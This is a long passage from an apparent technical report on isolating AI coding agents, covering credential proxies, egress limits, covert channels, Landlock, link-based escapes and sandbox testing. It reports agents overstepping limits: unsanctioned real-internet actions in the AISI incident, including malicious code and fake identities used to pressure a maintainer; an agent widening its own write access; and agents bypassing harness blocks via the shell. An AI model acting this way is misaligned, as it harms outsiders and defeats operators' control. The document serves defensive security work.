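*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security architecture for healthcare that puts such a proxy in a separate container beside each agent. An audit had found keys scattered across start-up scripts, configuration files and workspaces. An attacker who takes over an agent can send requests through the proxy but can't read the keys.

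Kenney and colleagues tested a proxy of this kind that their own company makes. A request to GitHub succeeded with the key added outside the sandbox. Code in the sandbox found no key in its environment, its request or the files it checked, and the proxy sent no key to unrelated services. All 16 checks had the expected security outcome. The successful request matters because a sandbox with no network access at all would have passed the other checks.

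A second connection stayed secure but didn't work, because the proxy put the key in the wrong part of the request. The test was small and didn't cover redirects or an approved service that becomes malicious. A service that repeats the key in its response could expose it unless the proxy also filters responses.

Hiding a key also doesn't reduce what the key permits. An agent that never sees the key can still ask the proxy to delete a database if the key and the policy allow it. Kenney and colleagues scored threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. By their own judgement, the proxy reduced the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduced the score for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15.

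Tokens should therefore be narrow as well as short-lived. A token that can only read one repository can't be used to delete it, and a token that expires after an hour is useless if someone finds it in a log the next day. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task needs, ideally through a broker that issues short-lived tokens. The broker in *CapSeal* (2026) withholds the secrets from the agent and gives it revocable permissions for particular kinds of operation. Any such broker is part of the trusted base, and it is an attractive target because it holds all the credentials.

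Deciding what to hide is harder on a developer's own computer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes secrets in fixed places, such as cloud logins, from files that a harness identifies as secret by their names. Hiding the fixed places rarely interferes with work, but the named files are often part of the project, and hiding them may break it. The laboratory in the rule experiment avoids this choice because its workspace is new and needs no credentials.

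### Restricting egress

If the agent needs a secret, or the operators can't be sure they have removed it, the operators have to restrict the routes out of the sandbox. The safest starting point is to block all network traffic and then allow only what the task requires. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on the container platform Kubernetes, does this and allows agents to reach the internal name service, a gateway and a list of approved hosts, which typically contains only the model provider. Sandboxes that run code usually get no external access.

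Sandboxes need a separate restriction on name resolution, the lookup that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The lookup can carry data out even if the firewall blocks the connection that would have followed. NVIDIA recommends allowing only designated, trusted resolvers, but data can still leave if those resolvers forward every unknown name to outside servers. A sandbox with a short list of destinations is therefore better off with a resolver that answers only for those.

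Each connection also has to end at the destination the policy allows. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design for confining compromised coding agents in which only a broker can open connections. The broker checks every redirect against the policy, and approving one service on a host doesn't allow access to the others.

Many agents need network access mainly to install software. The sandboxes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) can send installation requests to internal mirrors or fixed snapshots, which reduces the need to contact public servers. The system also records which sandbox made each request, so operators can later trace where data went.

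A blocked request should return an explicit error. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), which reconstructs how a group of agents coordinated through a public wiki, found that silently returning an empty response wasted more of the agents' time than an explicit refusal, because the program that made the request hung instead of failing.

### Why an approved destination extends the agent's reach

An approved service can do things for the agent that the sandbox would block. If the service fetches other addresses on request, the agent can reach those addresses through it. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* reports that this made a list of approved hosts ineffective at limiting what the agents could reach. The operators' rule that agents could only retrieve data, not send it, didn't protect the destination either.

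Secrets can also leave through an approved service that many customers use. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a system for running coding agents, points out that restricting a key to one domain doesn't prevent misuse within that domain. An agent with a key for a code-hosting service could publish private code there without contacting any unapproved address.

Agents may also escape through flaws in a service they are allowed to use, as they did through a shared service in the July 2026 incident. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) compare eight frameworks for evaluating coding agents, including their own, and find that none fully prevents the misuse of permitted access.

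Lists of approved destinations can be long, and a general-purpose list makes it hard to say where data can't go. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under security restrictions, uses a fixed list of 205 entries, adapted from the default for the web version of Anthropic's coding agent. If each entry independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leading to a service that could pass data on to strangers, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁵, or about 87%.

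The policy should therefore cover operations as well as hosts. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a component outside the model check the type of request, the path, the customer account and the amount of data. If the agent only needs a few software packages, a local copy of them is simpler.

### Covert channels and the size of a secret

Even without a network connection, an agent might signal through one of Lampson's covert channels, such as system load, and no practical sandbox eliminates them all. Whether one matters depends largely on how much information the adversary needs. A channel that carries C bits per second needs

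t = S / C

seconds to transmit S bits. The table uses one bit per second and, for comparison, a thousand.

| Asset | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden rule | 10 bits | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| The operator's identity, from a list of 1,000 employees | about 10 bits | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| A cryptographic key | 256 bits | about 4 minutes | about a quarter of a second |
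| A one-megabyte document | 8 million bits | about 3 months | about 2 hours |
| A terabyte of data | 8 trillion bits | about 250,000 years | about 250 years |

A channel that leaks one bit per second is too slow to threaten a terabyte of data as a whole, but it can expose a key. The same arithmetic applies to a hidden evaluation rule, although the rule would leak into the sandbox rather than out of it. Because the rule is only ten bits long, slowing the leak does little to protect it during an hour-long run.

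A partial leak also does more damage to a small secret. Leaking three bits of the rule cuts the possibilities from 1,024 to 128, while leaking three bits of a 256-bit key leaves 2²⁵³, still far too many to try. With a large collection of files, the danger is that an agent that can read them can pick out the one password and send only that.

Short-lived tokens help against slow channels. At 0.1 bits per second, a 256-bit token takes about 43 minutes to transmit. If it expires after 15 minutes, at most 90 bits get out, and the remaining 166 are too many to guess. But an adversary with a thousand sandboxes that can all read the same token could send a different part from each and finish in less than three seconds.

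Operators should examine the permitted channels before the covert ones. A 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal characters long, so it fits easily in a one-page report. In the rule experiment, the submission form can accept only one of the 1,024 rules, so a submission can carry at most ten bits. The tool outputs that the harness sends to the model provider have no such limit.

### People outside the experiment

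Egress controls also protect people outside the experiment. An agent can harm them without taking any secret, for example by overloading a website or deceiving somebody. Threat models that list only the rule, the secrets and the host's files leave these people out, although SideKernel's network boundary covers them.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models in 122 runs on simulated computer networks in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

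The agents reached the internet without breaking out of the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them access to download tools. AISI also had the developers' misuse filters switched off to measure the models' full abilities. Willison (2026), a programmer who covered the report on his blog, said the institute had accidentally attacked other companies. That is compatible with AISI's statement that the sandbox held, because the sandbox protected AISI's own systems and left the internet open.

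Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are weak evidence for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some agents used material that earlier ones had left online.

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence in solving a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended scope to succeed. But agents also exceeded the scope in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, and AISI says the need for such an instruction had not been clear.

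The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring flagged it on 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now building finer network controls and live monitoring for these tests, and will require a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. If agents need the internet only to download tools, an internal mirror would remove most of the danger, though it would somewhat reduce the realism that AISI wants to preserve.

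Smaller effects on outsiders are easy to overlook. Baek and colleagues ran most services as local copies but connected some agents to a real messaging workspace, where actual users could see the agents' posts. In the flight-booking task, an agent added two flights to a real calendar although it had never confirmed the booking.

The sandbox in the rule experiment has no network connection, so the laboratory can add outsiders to its list of assets without adding a control. If the laboratory later gives the agent web access, it must first decide which sites the agent may contact and what the agent may do there.

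## Why protect files outside the workspace?

In the rule experiment, none of the agent's processes may create, change or delete anything on the host outside the workspace. Stealing a secret leaves the original in place, but a bad write changes the host. It can destroy somebody's data, break another job on the same machine, alter the scorer, or change settings that other programs later use.

### Damage now and damage later

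An agent that overwrites a document does damage immediately, but other writes have no effect until a program reads the file, perhaps days after the agent has stopped. A typical example is a shell's start-up file, which, as NVIDIA points out, runs automatically. A line that the agent adds to it takes effect when the user next opens a terminal.

| What the agent writes to | Damage during the run | Damage after the agent has stopped |
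|---|---|---|
| The user's data | A document is lost or wrong | A backup replaces the last good copy |
| Other jobs | A job crashes or reads a wrong input | Later jobs reuse the altered file from a shared cache |
| The scorer | This run gets a wrong score | So does every later run |
| Settings | The agent's next command has weaker limits | Another program obeys the change with the user's full rights |

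Delayed damage is harder to contain. Stopping the agent ends its processes but leaves the files it created or changed in place, and the program that later uses a changed setting usually runs outside the sandbox. Operators who inspect the host right after a run may find everything working.

An agent doesn't have to be hostile to change files outside its workspace. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) mentions an agent that was asked to create a file. It gave itself write access to the whole home directory by editing the setting that lists its writable directories, then wrote there. The paper tests a safeguard that blocks changes to six settings, including that list, the list of forbidden commands and the list of people who may send the agent messages. The agent can still change every other setting, even those that enable new tools. For an experiment, it is simpler to keep all of the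 agent's settings outside the sandbox.

### A write policy in four lines

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained agents to work through shell commands and ran each command in a sandbox with an exact policy. W is the working directory, P_ro is a fixed set of system directories, and P is the process that runs the command, together with all its descendants. The policy is:

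writes(P) ⊆ W

reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ P_ro

net(P) = ∅

wall(P) ≤ T_wall

The command can write only in the workspace W and read only in W and the system directories. It has no network access. If it runs longer than the time limit T_wall, which was ten seconds in this study, a watchdog kills it and every process it started.

A sandbox keeps an evaluation rule hidden by restricting what agents can read. *Permission Denied* gives its agents read-only access to the system directories, and describes this as a restriction on tampering rather than a guarantee of confidentiality. That would protect the laboratory's files from damage, but an agent could still read a copy of the rule stored in one of those directories.

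A command can also do harm while obeying the policy, for example by deleting everything in W, so Su and Wen reject commands that match known patterns for recursive deletion or runaway process creation. This filter is a useful addition, but it can miss commands that have the same effect and are written differently. A limit on the number of processes would prevent runaway process creation more reliably, but the policy doesn't limit processes, disk space or memory.

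### How Landlock enforces the file rules

Su and Wen enforce the two file rules with Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. *Sandlock* uses Landlock for the same purpose, and so does OpenShell, an NVIDIA agent runtime that Abdollahi and colleagues describe.

The kernel's documentation, written by Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out the procedure. Before running the agent's command, the launching program:

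1. lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading, writing and deleting files;
2. adds rules, each of which permits some of those actions in one directory tree;
3. gives up the ability to gain privileges by running special executables;
4. applies the rules to itself.

From then on, the kernel blocks any listed action that no rule permits. Every process the program starts inherits the restrictions. Processes can add restrictions but not remove them. If the agent's command starts a script and the script starts another program, the same limits apply to all three, however the agent worded the command.

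Landlock controls only the actions listed in a policy. Salaün treats truncation, which shortens or empties an existing file, as a separate action. Su and Wen's published list doesn't include it, so anyone who copies their policy should add it.

Older kernels also support fewer of these controls. Salaün recommends using whatever the kernel offers, and his example code returns without an error if Landlock is missing. That is reasonable for an application that needs some protection from its own bugs. A laboratory that claims its agent couldn't write to the host should not start the agent if the kernel lacks the controls that claim depends on. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific agents that tests the boundary by attempting a real write and doesn't start if it can't establish the boundary.

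The rules must also refer to the directories as the agent sees them. Containers often use OverlayFS, a Linux file system that merges several directory trees into one. Landlock treats the merged tree as separate from its parts, so a rule that restricts one of the parts does not restrict the merged tree.

### Why the spelling of a path is not enough

An agent could write outside the workspace if the sandbox checks only that a path begins with the workspace's name, because the file system determines which file the path leads to. A *symbolic link* redirects one path to another, so a path inside the workspace can lead to a file in the user's home directory. A *hard link* gives one file two names. On a file system that ignores case, several spellings lead to the same file.

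*Names Are Not Objects* cites a case in which six coding assistants wrote to a file in the user's home directory through a link inside the project. Their approval dialogs showed only the link's name, so the user approved the write without learning which file it would change.

The paper's remedy is to authorise the file the operation will actually use, and then use only that file. Its broker, the trusted program that handles every request from the agent, first follows all links to find where the path leads. It rejects the request if the path leads outside the workspace, and applies its other rules to the resolved path instead of the one the agent supplied.

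Another process could replace a directory with a link after the broker resolves and checks the path but before it writes. The broker therefore opens the workspace and walks down the resolved path one directory at a time, and the operation fails if it meets a link. To write, it creates a new file in the directory it has reached and renames it over the target. If somebody has put a link there in the meantime, the rename replaces the link instead of following it.

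*ParseGap* (2026), which tests whether coding agents authorise the same commands that their shells execute, also checks each target before the command runs and again when it opens the file. It rejects files with more than one hard link because another link to the same file may be outside the workspace. It empties a file only after it has opened the file and the file has passed the check, so a rejected file keeps its contents.

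Landlock makes much of this unnecessary, because the kernel checks each access as it happens and ties each rule to a directory rather than a path string. But the kernel checks the path a process uses to reach a file, so a process could still access a file outside the workspace if that file also has a name inside it. This is another reason to start each run with a fresh workspace that contains no such files.

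These checks are easy to get wrong. *Names Are Not Objects* reports eight flaws in its own code, found during the development of its broker. Seven were mismatches between a name and the thing it referred to.

### When host programs trust the workspace

A policy that confines writes to the workspace limits only the agent's own processes, even when it is perfectly enforced. If a program outside the sandbox takes instructions from a file in the workspace, the policy does not limit where that program can write. If the program can write anywhere in the user's home directory, whoever controls its instructions can, in effect, write there too.

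Developers' computers run many such programs. Code editors run tasks defined in a project folder, and version-control tools apply settings stored with the code. Agent harnesses have *hooks*, commands that run automatically on events such as the submission of a prompt. *Names Are Not Objects* cites seven disclosed escapes, most of which left the sandbox intact and relied on a tool outside it that later ran a file from the workspace.

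For this reason, NVIDIA recommends that the operating system block writes outside the workspace, and that the agent never be able to change configuration files, even those inside the workspace. NVIDIA notes that hooks often run outside the sandbox, and that a harmful hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. Only the user should edit configuration files, and only by hand. The software shouldn't give the user the option to approve an agent's changes to these files, partly because people who see many approval requests start accepting them without reading.

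*Names Are Not Objects* proposes a less strict policy. Its broker always refuses writes to version-control metadata, but requires human approval for writes to most other files that outside programs might run. Each approval covers one operation on one resolved file and can be used only once. This suits developers who want an agent to repair a build script. In an experiment, the agent has no reason to edit configuration files, so NVIDIA's stricter rule is the better choice.

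A list of protected names can't cover every special directory, because some programs identify such a directory by its contents. The broker's rules therefore also protect the files those programs check for, whatever the directory is called.

*Names Are Not Objects* compared its broker with simpler defences in 74 scripted attacks. A list of permitted tools stopped 8. Adding the kind of command sandbox that deployed agents use raised that to 18. The broker let 2 attacks succeed and held 14 for human review. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to an approved destination. The same author designed the defence and the attacks, so these figures probably overstate how well the broker works. The broker also interfered with ordinary work, completing 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight approval prompts, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows.

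Contrary to NVIDIA's advice, *Permission Denied* leaves the harness's own directory writable. This matters less in a disposable container if nobody uses the harness there again after the run. On a developer's computer, a writable harness directory would let the agent change settings for its next session.

Another approach is to delay the effect of every write. *Sandlock* can capture the agent's changes in a separate copy of the workspace, and the operator can later accept or discard them. Accepting them is safe only if somebody notices any harmful file among the useful ones. The laboratory in the rule experiment can discard everything, because it only needs the agent to name a rule.

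### Seven runners and their canaries

The evaluation kit in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* shows how much can go wrong on the host. The kit tests small coding agents on a workstation, and its first setup ran their commands without any sandbox. In its threat model, the adversary is the code that the agent writes, and kernel exploits are out of scope.

In this kit, a canary is a scripted attack whose outcome a machine can check. AI agents wrote the kit's code and its attacks. Separate AI agents, called verifiers, rebuilt or reran the work and tried to break it. A human owner approved the isolation, the machine time and the release, but "verified" in the paper means that the AI agents checked something, not that a human reviewed it.

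The project went through seven versions of the *runner*, the part that starts and contains each job. Every version passed all of its canaries.

| Runner | Canaries passed | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One container per command | 52 of 52 | 4 high-severity |
| 2. Same design, hardened | 60 of 60 | 4 high-severity, and 1 that remained untested |
| 3. One container per job | 98 of 98 | 1 high-severity, 2 medium |
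| 4. Filter added for requests to the model | 134 of 134 | Medium at most |
| 5. Filter tightened | 159 of 159 | Medium at most |
| 6. Filter tightened again | 191 of 191 | Medium at most |
| 7. Final | 200 of 200 | None of high or medium severity |

The second version initially passed only 57 of its 60 canaries, and the score rose to 60 after the builders corrected the canaries themselves.

No attack in any round broke out of the container's own isolation or gained privileges. All nine high-severity routes went through something that the host shared with the container. Some used steps on the host that handled files the agent had written, such as installing a package or cleaning up after a job. These steps ran with the host's rights and treated the files as harmless. The results included a leaked host file and an overwritten one. Other routes used up the host's disk. The last went through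 the model server, which could contact network addresses on the agent's behalf even though the container had no network.

A test that runs only inside the sandbox can miss such problems. The boundary script in the rule experiment has this weakness, because it tries to read, connect and write from inside. The laboratory should also run its own collection and clean-up steps on a workspace full of awkward files and check that nothing outside has changed. Better still, the workspace could be a temporary file system that disappears with the container, so no program on the host has to touch the agent's files.

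### Using up the host

An agent can harm the host without changing any existing files. If it fills the disk, other jobs can't save their results and the harness may be unable to write its log. If it uses up the memory, the kernel starts killing processes, possibly including somebody else's. If it starts too many processes, the host may be unable to start new ones.

A job can fill the host disk very quickly. In the first runner, a job reserved 10 GiB in 0.005 seconds. In the second, one reserved 6 GiB in 0.012 seconds, and another test created 200,000 files in 2.4 seconds. A monitor that checks the disk once a second would be far too slow, so the limit on disk use has to be in place before the job starts. It should cover the number of files as well as their total size, because many file systems can reach their maximum number of files while they still have free space.

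Su and Wen's time limit doesn't solve this problem, because at the speed measured in the second runner, a command could create more than 800,000 files in ten seconds. *Research-Native by Construction* acknowledges a similar gap on Apple computers, where its sandbox can block writes and network access but can't cap memory or the number of processes. The transcript of each run records which controls were missing.

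The host must also be able to supply the combined limits of all jobs running at once. The final runner allows each job 10 GiB of memory and 4,096 processes, and runs eight jobs at a time. Together they could use 80 GiB and 32,768 processes without any job exceeding its own limit.

Ordinary workloads can exhaust a host too. During a later experiment with 4,620 jobs, the kit stopped once when the runner reached its limit on open files, and again when memory ran out and the kernel killed the model server. The paper gives no cause for either failure. The threat model for the rule experiment should cover resource exhaustion, but doesn't mention it. A puzzle with ten lamps needs little disk space or memory, so the laboratory can set tight limits without affecting the result.

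### The final design

The final runner starts a new container for each job, with no network and a read-only system directory tree. The agent's code runs as an unprivileged user with no Linux capabilities, and a filter limits which system calls it can make. Besides the limits on memory and processes, each job gets two processor cores and temporary storage capped in size and number of files.

The job can send requests only through a socket, a local communication channel, to a program that forwards them to the model. This program accepts only text requests for a model response, with approved fields and an approved prompt template, and limits their size and rate. Before the agent starts, the runner compares eight recorded hashes of the container image, code, settings and model files with the current ones, and stops if any differ.

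In the paper's tests, the new runner graded 481 tasks the same way as the previous version. The correct solution always passed and an empty one never did. The runner completed about 250 jobs an hour. When the project killed the runner to test whether a job could outlive it, the container disappeared within 149 seconds and sent no more requests to the model. That delay is acceptable for a job with no network, but the laboratory should wait for the container to disappear before starting anything that assumes the old job is over.

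Some exposure remains. The containers share the host's kernel, and root inside a container has the same user ID as root on the host. The code that interprets requests runs in the trusted runner, so a flaw in that code would be serious. A job that stays within its limits can also slow down others by using the model server heavily.

### What 200 passes can prove

If the 200 canaries were independent random trials, statistics would put an upper bound on the failure rate. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

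p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 200, the bound is about 1.5%. If every job attacked the sandbox, that would still allow almost four failures an hour on a runner that completes 250 jobs an hour. A bound of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes.

But the builders chose the scripted attacks from those they could think of, so the tests are not random trials. An agent that adapts may try something else. The failure rate also isn't fixed, because a route that nobody scripted causes no failures until an agent finds it, and may then work every time.

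The calculation can be misleading. It would have given upper bounds of 5.6%, 4.9% and 3.0% for the kit's first three versions, but all three had high-severity weaknesses that somebody later demonstrated.

The canaries prove that 200 particular attacks failed against one build. This is useful, especially after a software update, when rerunning the attacks can reveal that an old vulnerability has returned. The paper appropriately claims only that no tested attack by the stated adversary succeeded while the eight hashes matched.

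The verifiers had already found holes in versions with perfect scores, so their failure to find another serious weakness is probably better evidence of security than the number of canaries. But builders and verifiers that are both AI agents may overlook the same things. An attack by a human specialist would probably provide more evidence than another hundred scripts from the same builders.

The result also may not hold for the public release, which is a copy with changed identifiers and two rewritten canaries. Nobody had run that copy in a container when the paper appeared. A laboratory that adopts it should run the canaries on its own machine before relying on the 200 passes.

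## Do the controls cover what the threat model claims?

A control can pass all its tests, as the small-agent kit's early runners did, and still leave an asset exposed because the agent can reach it in a way the control doesn't cover. In the rule experiment, blocking shell commands from reading a file achieves little if the agent can open the same file in its editor. The laboratory therefore has to check its controls against each of the agent's tools as well as each asset.

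### Five places to set a limit

Operators can set a limit in the agent's written instructions, the harness's permissions, a process sandbox, a container or a virtual machine.

Written instructions can express any limit, including one that depends on an action's purpose, but they can't enforce it. Operators have to trust the model to read the instructions, understand them as intended and obey them. Instructions take little effort to write, but they can make the agent worse at its task.

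The harness checks its permission rules before it runs a tool. For its own file tools, it can compare the requested path with the rules. For a shell command, it can check only the text, and differently written commands can do the same thing. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Operators also have to trust the harness to apply its rules in the right order. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* says that a deny rule must take precedence over every permission mode and hook, but that its own harness doesn't yet meet this requirement. The main drawback of the rules is that they interrupt or refuse some legitimate work.

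In a process sandbox, such as one built with Landlock, the kernel restricts a command and everything it starts. The operators have to trust the kernel to enforce the restrictions and the harness to start each command inside the sandbox. The added delay can be small. *Sandlock* aims for a start-up time below 10 milliseconds, because a container adds too much overhead for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds.

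A container encloses a group of processes and shows them only the files that the operators mount. The trusted base includes the host's kernel, which the container shares, along with the container software and the list of mounts. Adding gVisor reduces the agent's direct contact with the kernel. *Caging the Agents* describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads about 20–40% slower. Neither slowdown mattered much, because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

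A virtual machine has its own kernel, so operators mainly have to trust the software that runs the machine, or the processor in a design like Airlock's. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, rates setup effort as low for a process sandbox, medium for a ready-made container and high for a virtual machine.

Counting security features is a poor way to choose between sandboxes. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) checked which of seven Linux hardening measures each product applies by default. gVisor applies four and one microVM product applies none, but the counts are hard to compare because gVisor is partly built from these measures, while a microVM adds them to a boundary it already has. Prasakis similarly thinks nobody can compare microVMs with Apple's process sandbox without first stating a threat model. Rashidi found that researchers almost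 never test isolation and access control against each other on a shared benchmark.

The table assumes that the harness runs shell commands in the process sandbox but runs its file tools itself, as Claude Code does.

| Layer | Hidden rule | Secrets | Files outside the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Ask the agent not to look | Ask it not to use or reveal them | Ask it not to write there |
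| Harness permissions | Stop file tools from reading listed paths; shell commands may get round them | Same, and can restrict web tools | Stop file tools from writing to listed paths; shell commands may get round them |
| Process sandbox | Stops shell commands from reading blocked paths, but not file tools | Same, and can restrict the network access of shell commands | Stops shell commands from writing there, but not file tools |
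| Container around the whole agent | Hides it unless somebody mounts it or copies it in | Same, but the harness's own key is now inside | Limits writes to the mounted directories, unless the kernel has a flaw |
| Virtual machine around the whole agent | As for a container | As for a container | Limits writes to the shared directories, unless the virtual machine software has a flaw |

Running the harness inside the container confines both shell commands and file tools, but it also puts the harness's API key and log inside. In the rule experiment, the key and log have to stay outside, so every tool the harness offers, including the file editor, has to run inside the sandbox.

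### A sandbox that missed the file tool

*SaltBench* relied on a process sandbox to keep its agents away from stored credentials and the harness's own files. Before the scored runs, probes tried to read protected files through the shell and the programs it started, and failed. The probes did not test the harness's file-reading tool, which ran in the harness's own process, outside the sandbox, and had no permission rule in the settings. The developer discovered this only after the scored runs.

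For the repair, the developer generated rules for the tools from the list of paths that already configured the sandbox. This produced 132 tool rules alongside 11 protected paths. A canary then tested the protection with and without those rules. Without them, the planted marker reached the agent's final message. With them, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file, and the marker appeared in neither the result nor the transcript. The run without the rules makes this test convincing because it shows that the canary could detect the leak.

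An audit of 278 earlier runs on one set of proof tasks found no attempt by an agent to access a protected path with its file tool. If the runs were independent, the rate of such attempts for those agents and tasks was probably below about 1.1%. Unlike the kit's scripted canaries, these agents chose their own actions. But the figure only measures how often they tried the open route, and that rate could change with a different model or a harder task.

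The mismatch also occurs in reverse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that harness failures contributed to 218 of them. In some cases, the harness blocked a read or deletion through its built-in tool, but the agent then performed the same operation through the shell.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's process sandbox covers shell commands, while file tools follow permission rules, and hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on and it can't start, Claude Code runs the commands unsandboxed unless it is configured to exit instead. A laboratory whose threat model relies on the sandbox should configure it to exit.

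The two policies can also differ in who may change them. The University of Vermont tells its Claude Code users that they can't override a centrally managed deny rule but can widen what the sandbox lets commands read.

Anthropic advises users to check the sandbox by asking the agent to run the test commands, because a command the user types usually runs outside the sandbox. The laboratory should run the same test through every tool the agent has.

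### When the description and the machine disagree

*SaltBench* also reports that the checker for one of its earlier tests, which decided whether an agent's Rust code passed verification, had been running without a sandbox. According to a comment in its source file, the checker ran in a sandbox, but a search of the file found no code to start one. A checker has to process files that the agent wrote, so running it without a sandbox puts both the scorer and the host at risk.

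A limit that is correct at launch can also go out of date during a run. *SaltBench* fixed each run's list of forbidden directories at the start, so the list didn't cover other runs' directories that appeared later. This may have left a gap in up to 41 of 520 runs. A scan of the 244 runs with Claude models found no attempt to reach another run's directory, but the Gemini runs had no equivalent scan. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime has a similar limitation on Linux, where it builds its list of protected files once and doesn't cover files that the session creates later.

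An earlier abstract of *SaltBench* claimed network isolation for all agents, but five Gemini runs had received web search results through their client. The current version claims isolation only for the Claude runs and excludes those five Gemini runs from every comparison.

A sandbox that is too strict can also spoil an experiment. In one set of *SaltBench* runs, the sandbox hid a software library the agents needed. Some builds failed, and some agents spent their time rebuilding the build environment instead of working on the task. *SaltBench* declared every run in the set invalid, including those that had passed, and repeated them all. The laboratory should therefore test both that forbidden actions fail and that permitted work succeeds.

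### Files that a program may read and the agent may not

Sometimes operators can't hide a file from the agent because a program the agent runs needs it. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a coding agent that works on fluid-flow simulation software containing unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read these models to build the program, but if the agent reads them, their contents enter a transcript that leaves the machine.

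The container, the permission rules and the sandbox can't distinguish the agent's read from the compiler's because none of them can identify which program is reading. The agent and the compiler use the same account, and the compiler runs as a child of the agent's shell. The container restricts accounts and mounted directories, the permission rules match command text and paths, and the sandbox matches paths. The instruction file can state the full rule but can't enforce it.

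Roy classified fifteen routes by which the contents could reach the agent:

| Covered by | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The container and the instruction file covered none. The permission rules alone covered one route, the harness's built-in file reader, which *SaltBench* had missed. The five uncovered routes go through programs that the rules already allow or that run outside the sandbox on the agent's behalf.

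Together the controls cover ten of the fifteen routes, but this is not a success rate, because each route stands for a class of actions and some are much more likely than others. Roy saw only two of the routes refused in practice. He classified most of the others from the configuration, the vendor's documentation and his own reasoning, without a second reviewer. The classification is good evidence of where to look for gaps in a similar setup.

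Roy also tracked his list of forbidden commands over five weeks, as it grew from 14 rules to 586. Its four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 new command names. The last revision still corrected the rules for fifteen commands, which had been blocked for a protected directory but not for a protected file, so the falling count of new names did not show that the list was nearly complete. Roy now generates all the rules from one inventory of protected targets, much as *SaltBench* generates its tool rules from one list of paths.

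Over seven weeks the harness refused 64 commands. Of these, 54 were chains in which only one part broke a rule, so the harness also blocked the parts that broke none. At least four of the refusals concerned the protected files.

Someone without administrator rights could instead put the protected files under a second account and let a trusted broker build the program. The agent would submit its code and receive a filtered reply. If the reply is only pass or fail, the agent can't see what to correct, but a compiler error message may quote a protected line. Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable, but not when the agent is there to help develop the code around them.

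The oracle in the rule experiment is a broker of this kind. The approach works better there than in Roy's case because the agent needs only the oracle's answers.

### What a rules file changed

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested written instructions on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small software projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral text of about the same length. Hidden tests graded the code.

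Three of the agents also met four boundaries, with one added rule in the rules file for each:

- a service refused a request, and the project documented a forbidden alternative;
- a destructive shortcut was available;
- the material contained a planted instruction;
- a file recommended an invented software package.

Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts. For the first three boundaries, a gate blocked and logged forbidden requests. It used a fixed list and no language model.

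Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every one. With the neutral text and no gate, a forbidden request reached the simulated service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service refused it in three of those seven.

These results don't show whether the file reduces crossings. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the runs at these three boundaries, both with the rules file and with no file, took place only behind the gate, where no crossing could succeed. The study would have been too small even without the mistake. Each condition had fifteen runs per boundary, with three agents each working once on each of five projects. No crossings in fifteen runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Dhuri had set a minimum of twenty observations for a verdict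 and doesn't give one.

One secondary result suggests that the file may have helped. Without it, OpenCode found an access token and sent it to the service in all five runs at the destructive boundary. With a rule against using such credentials, OpenCode tried to send a found token in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked it. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The evidence is weak, and it comes from one agent and one of many secondary measures.

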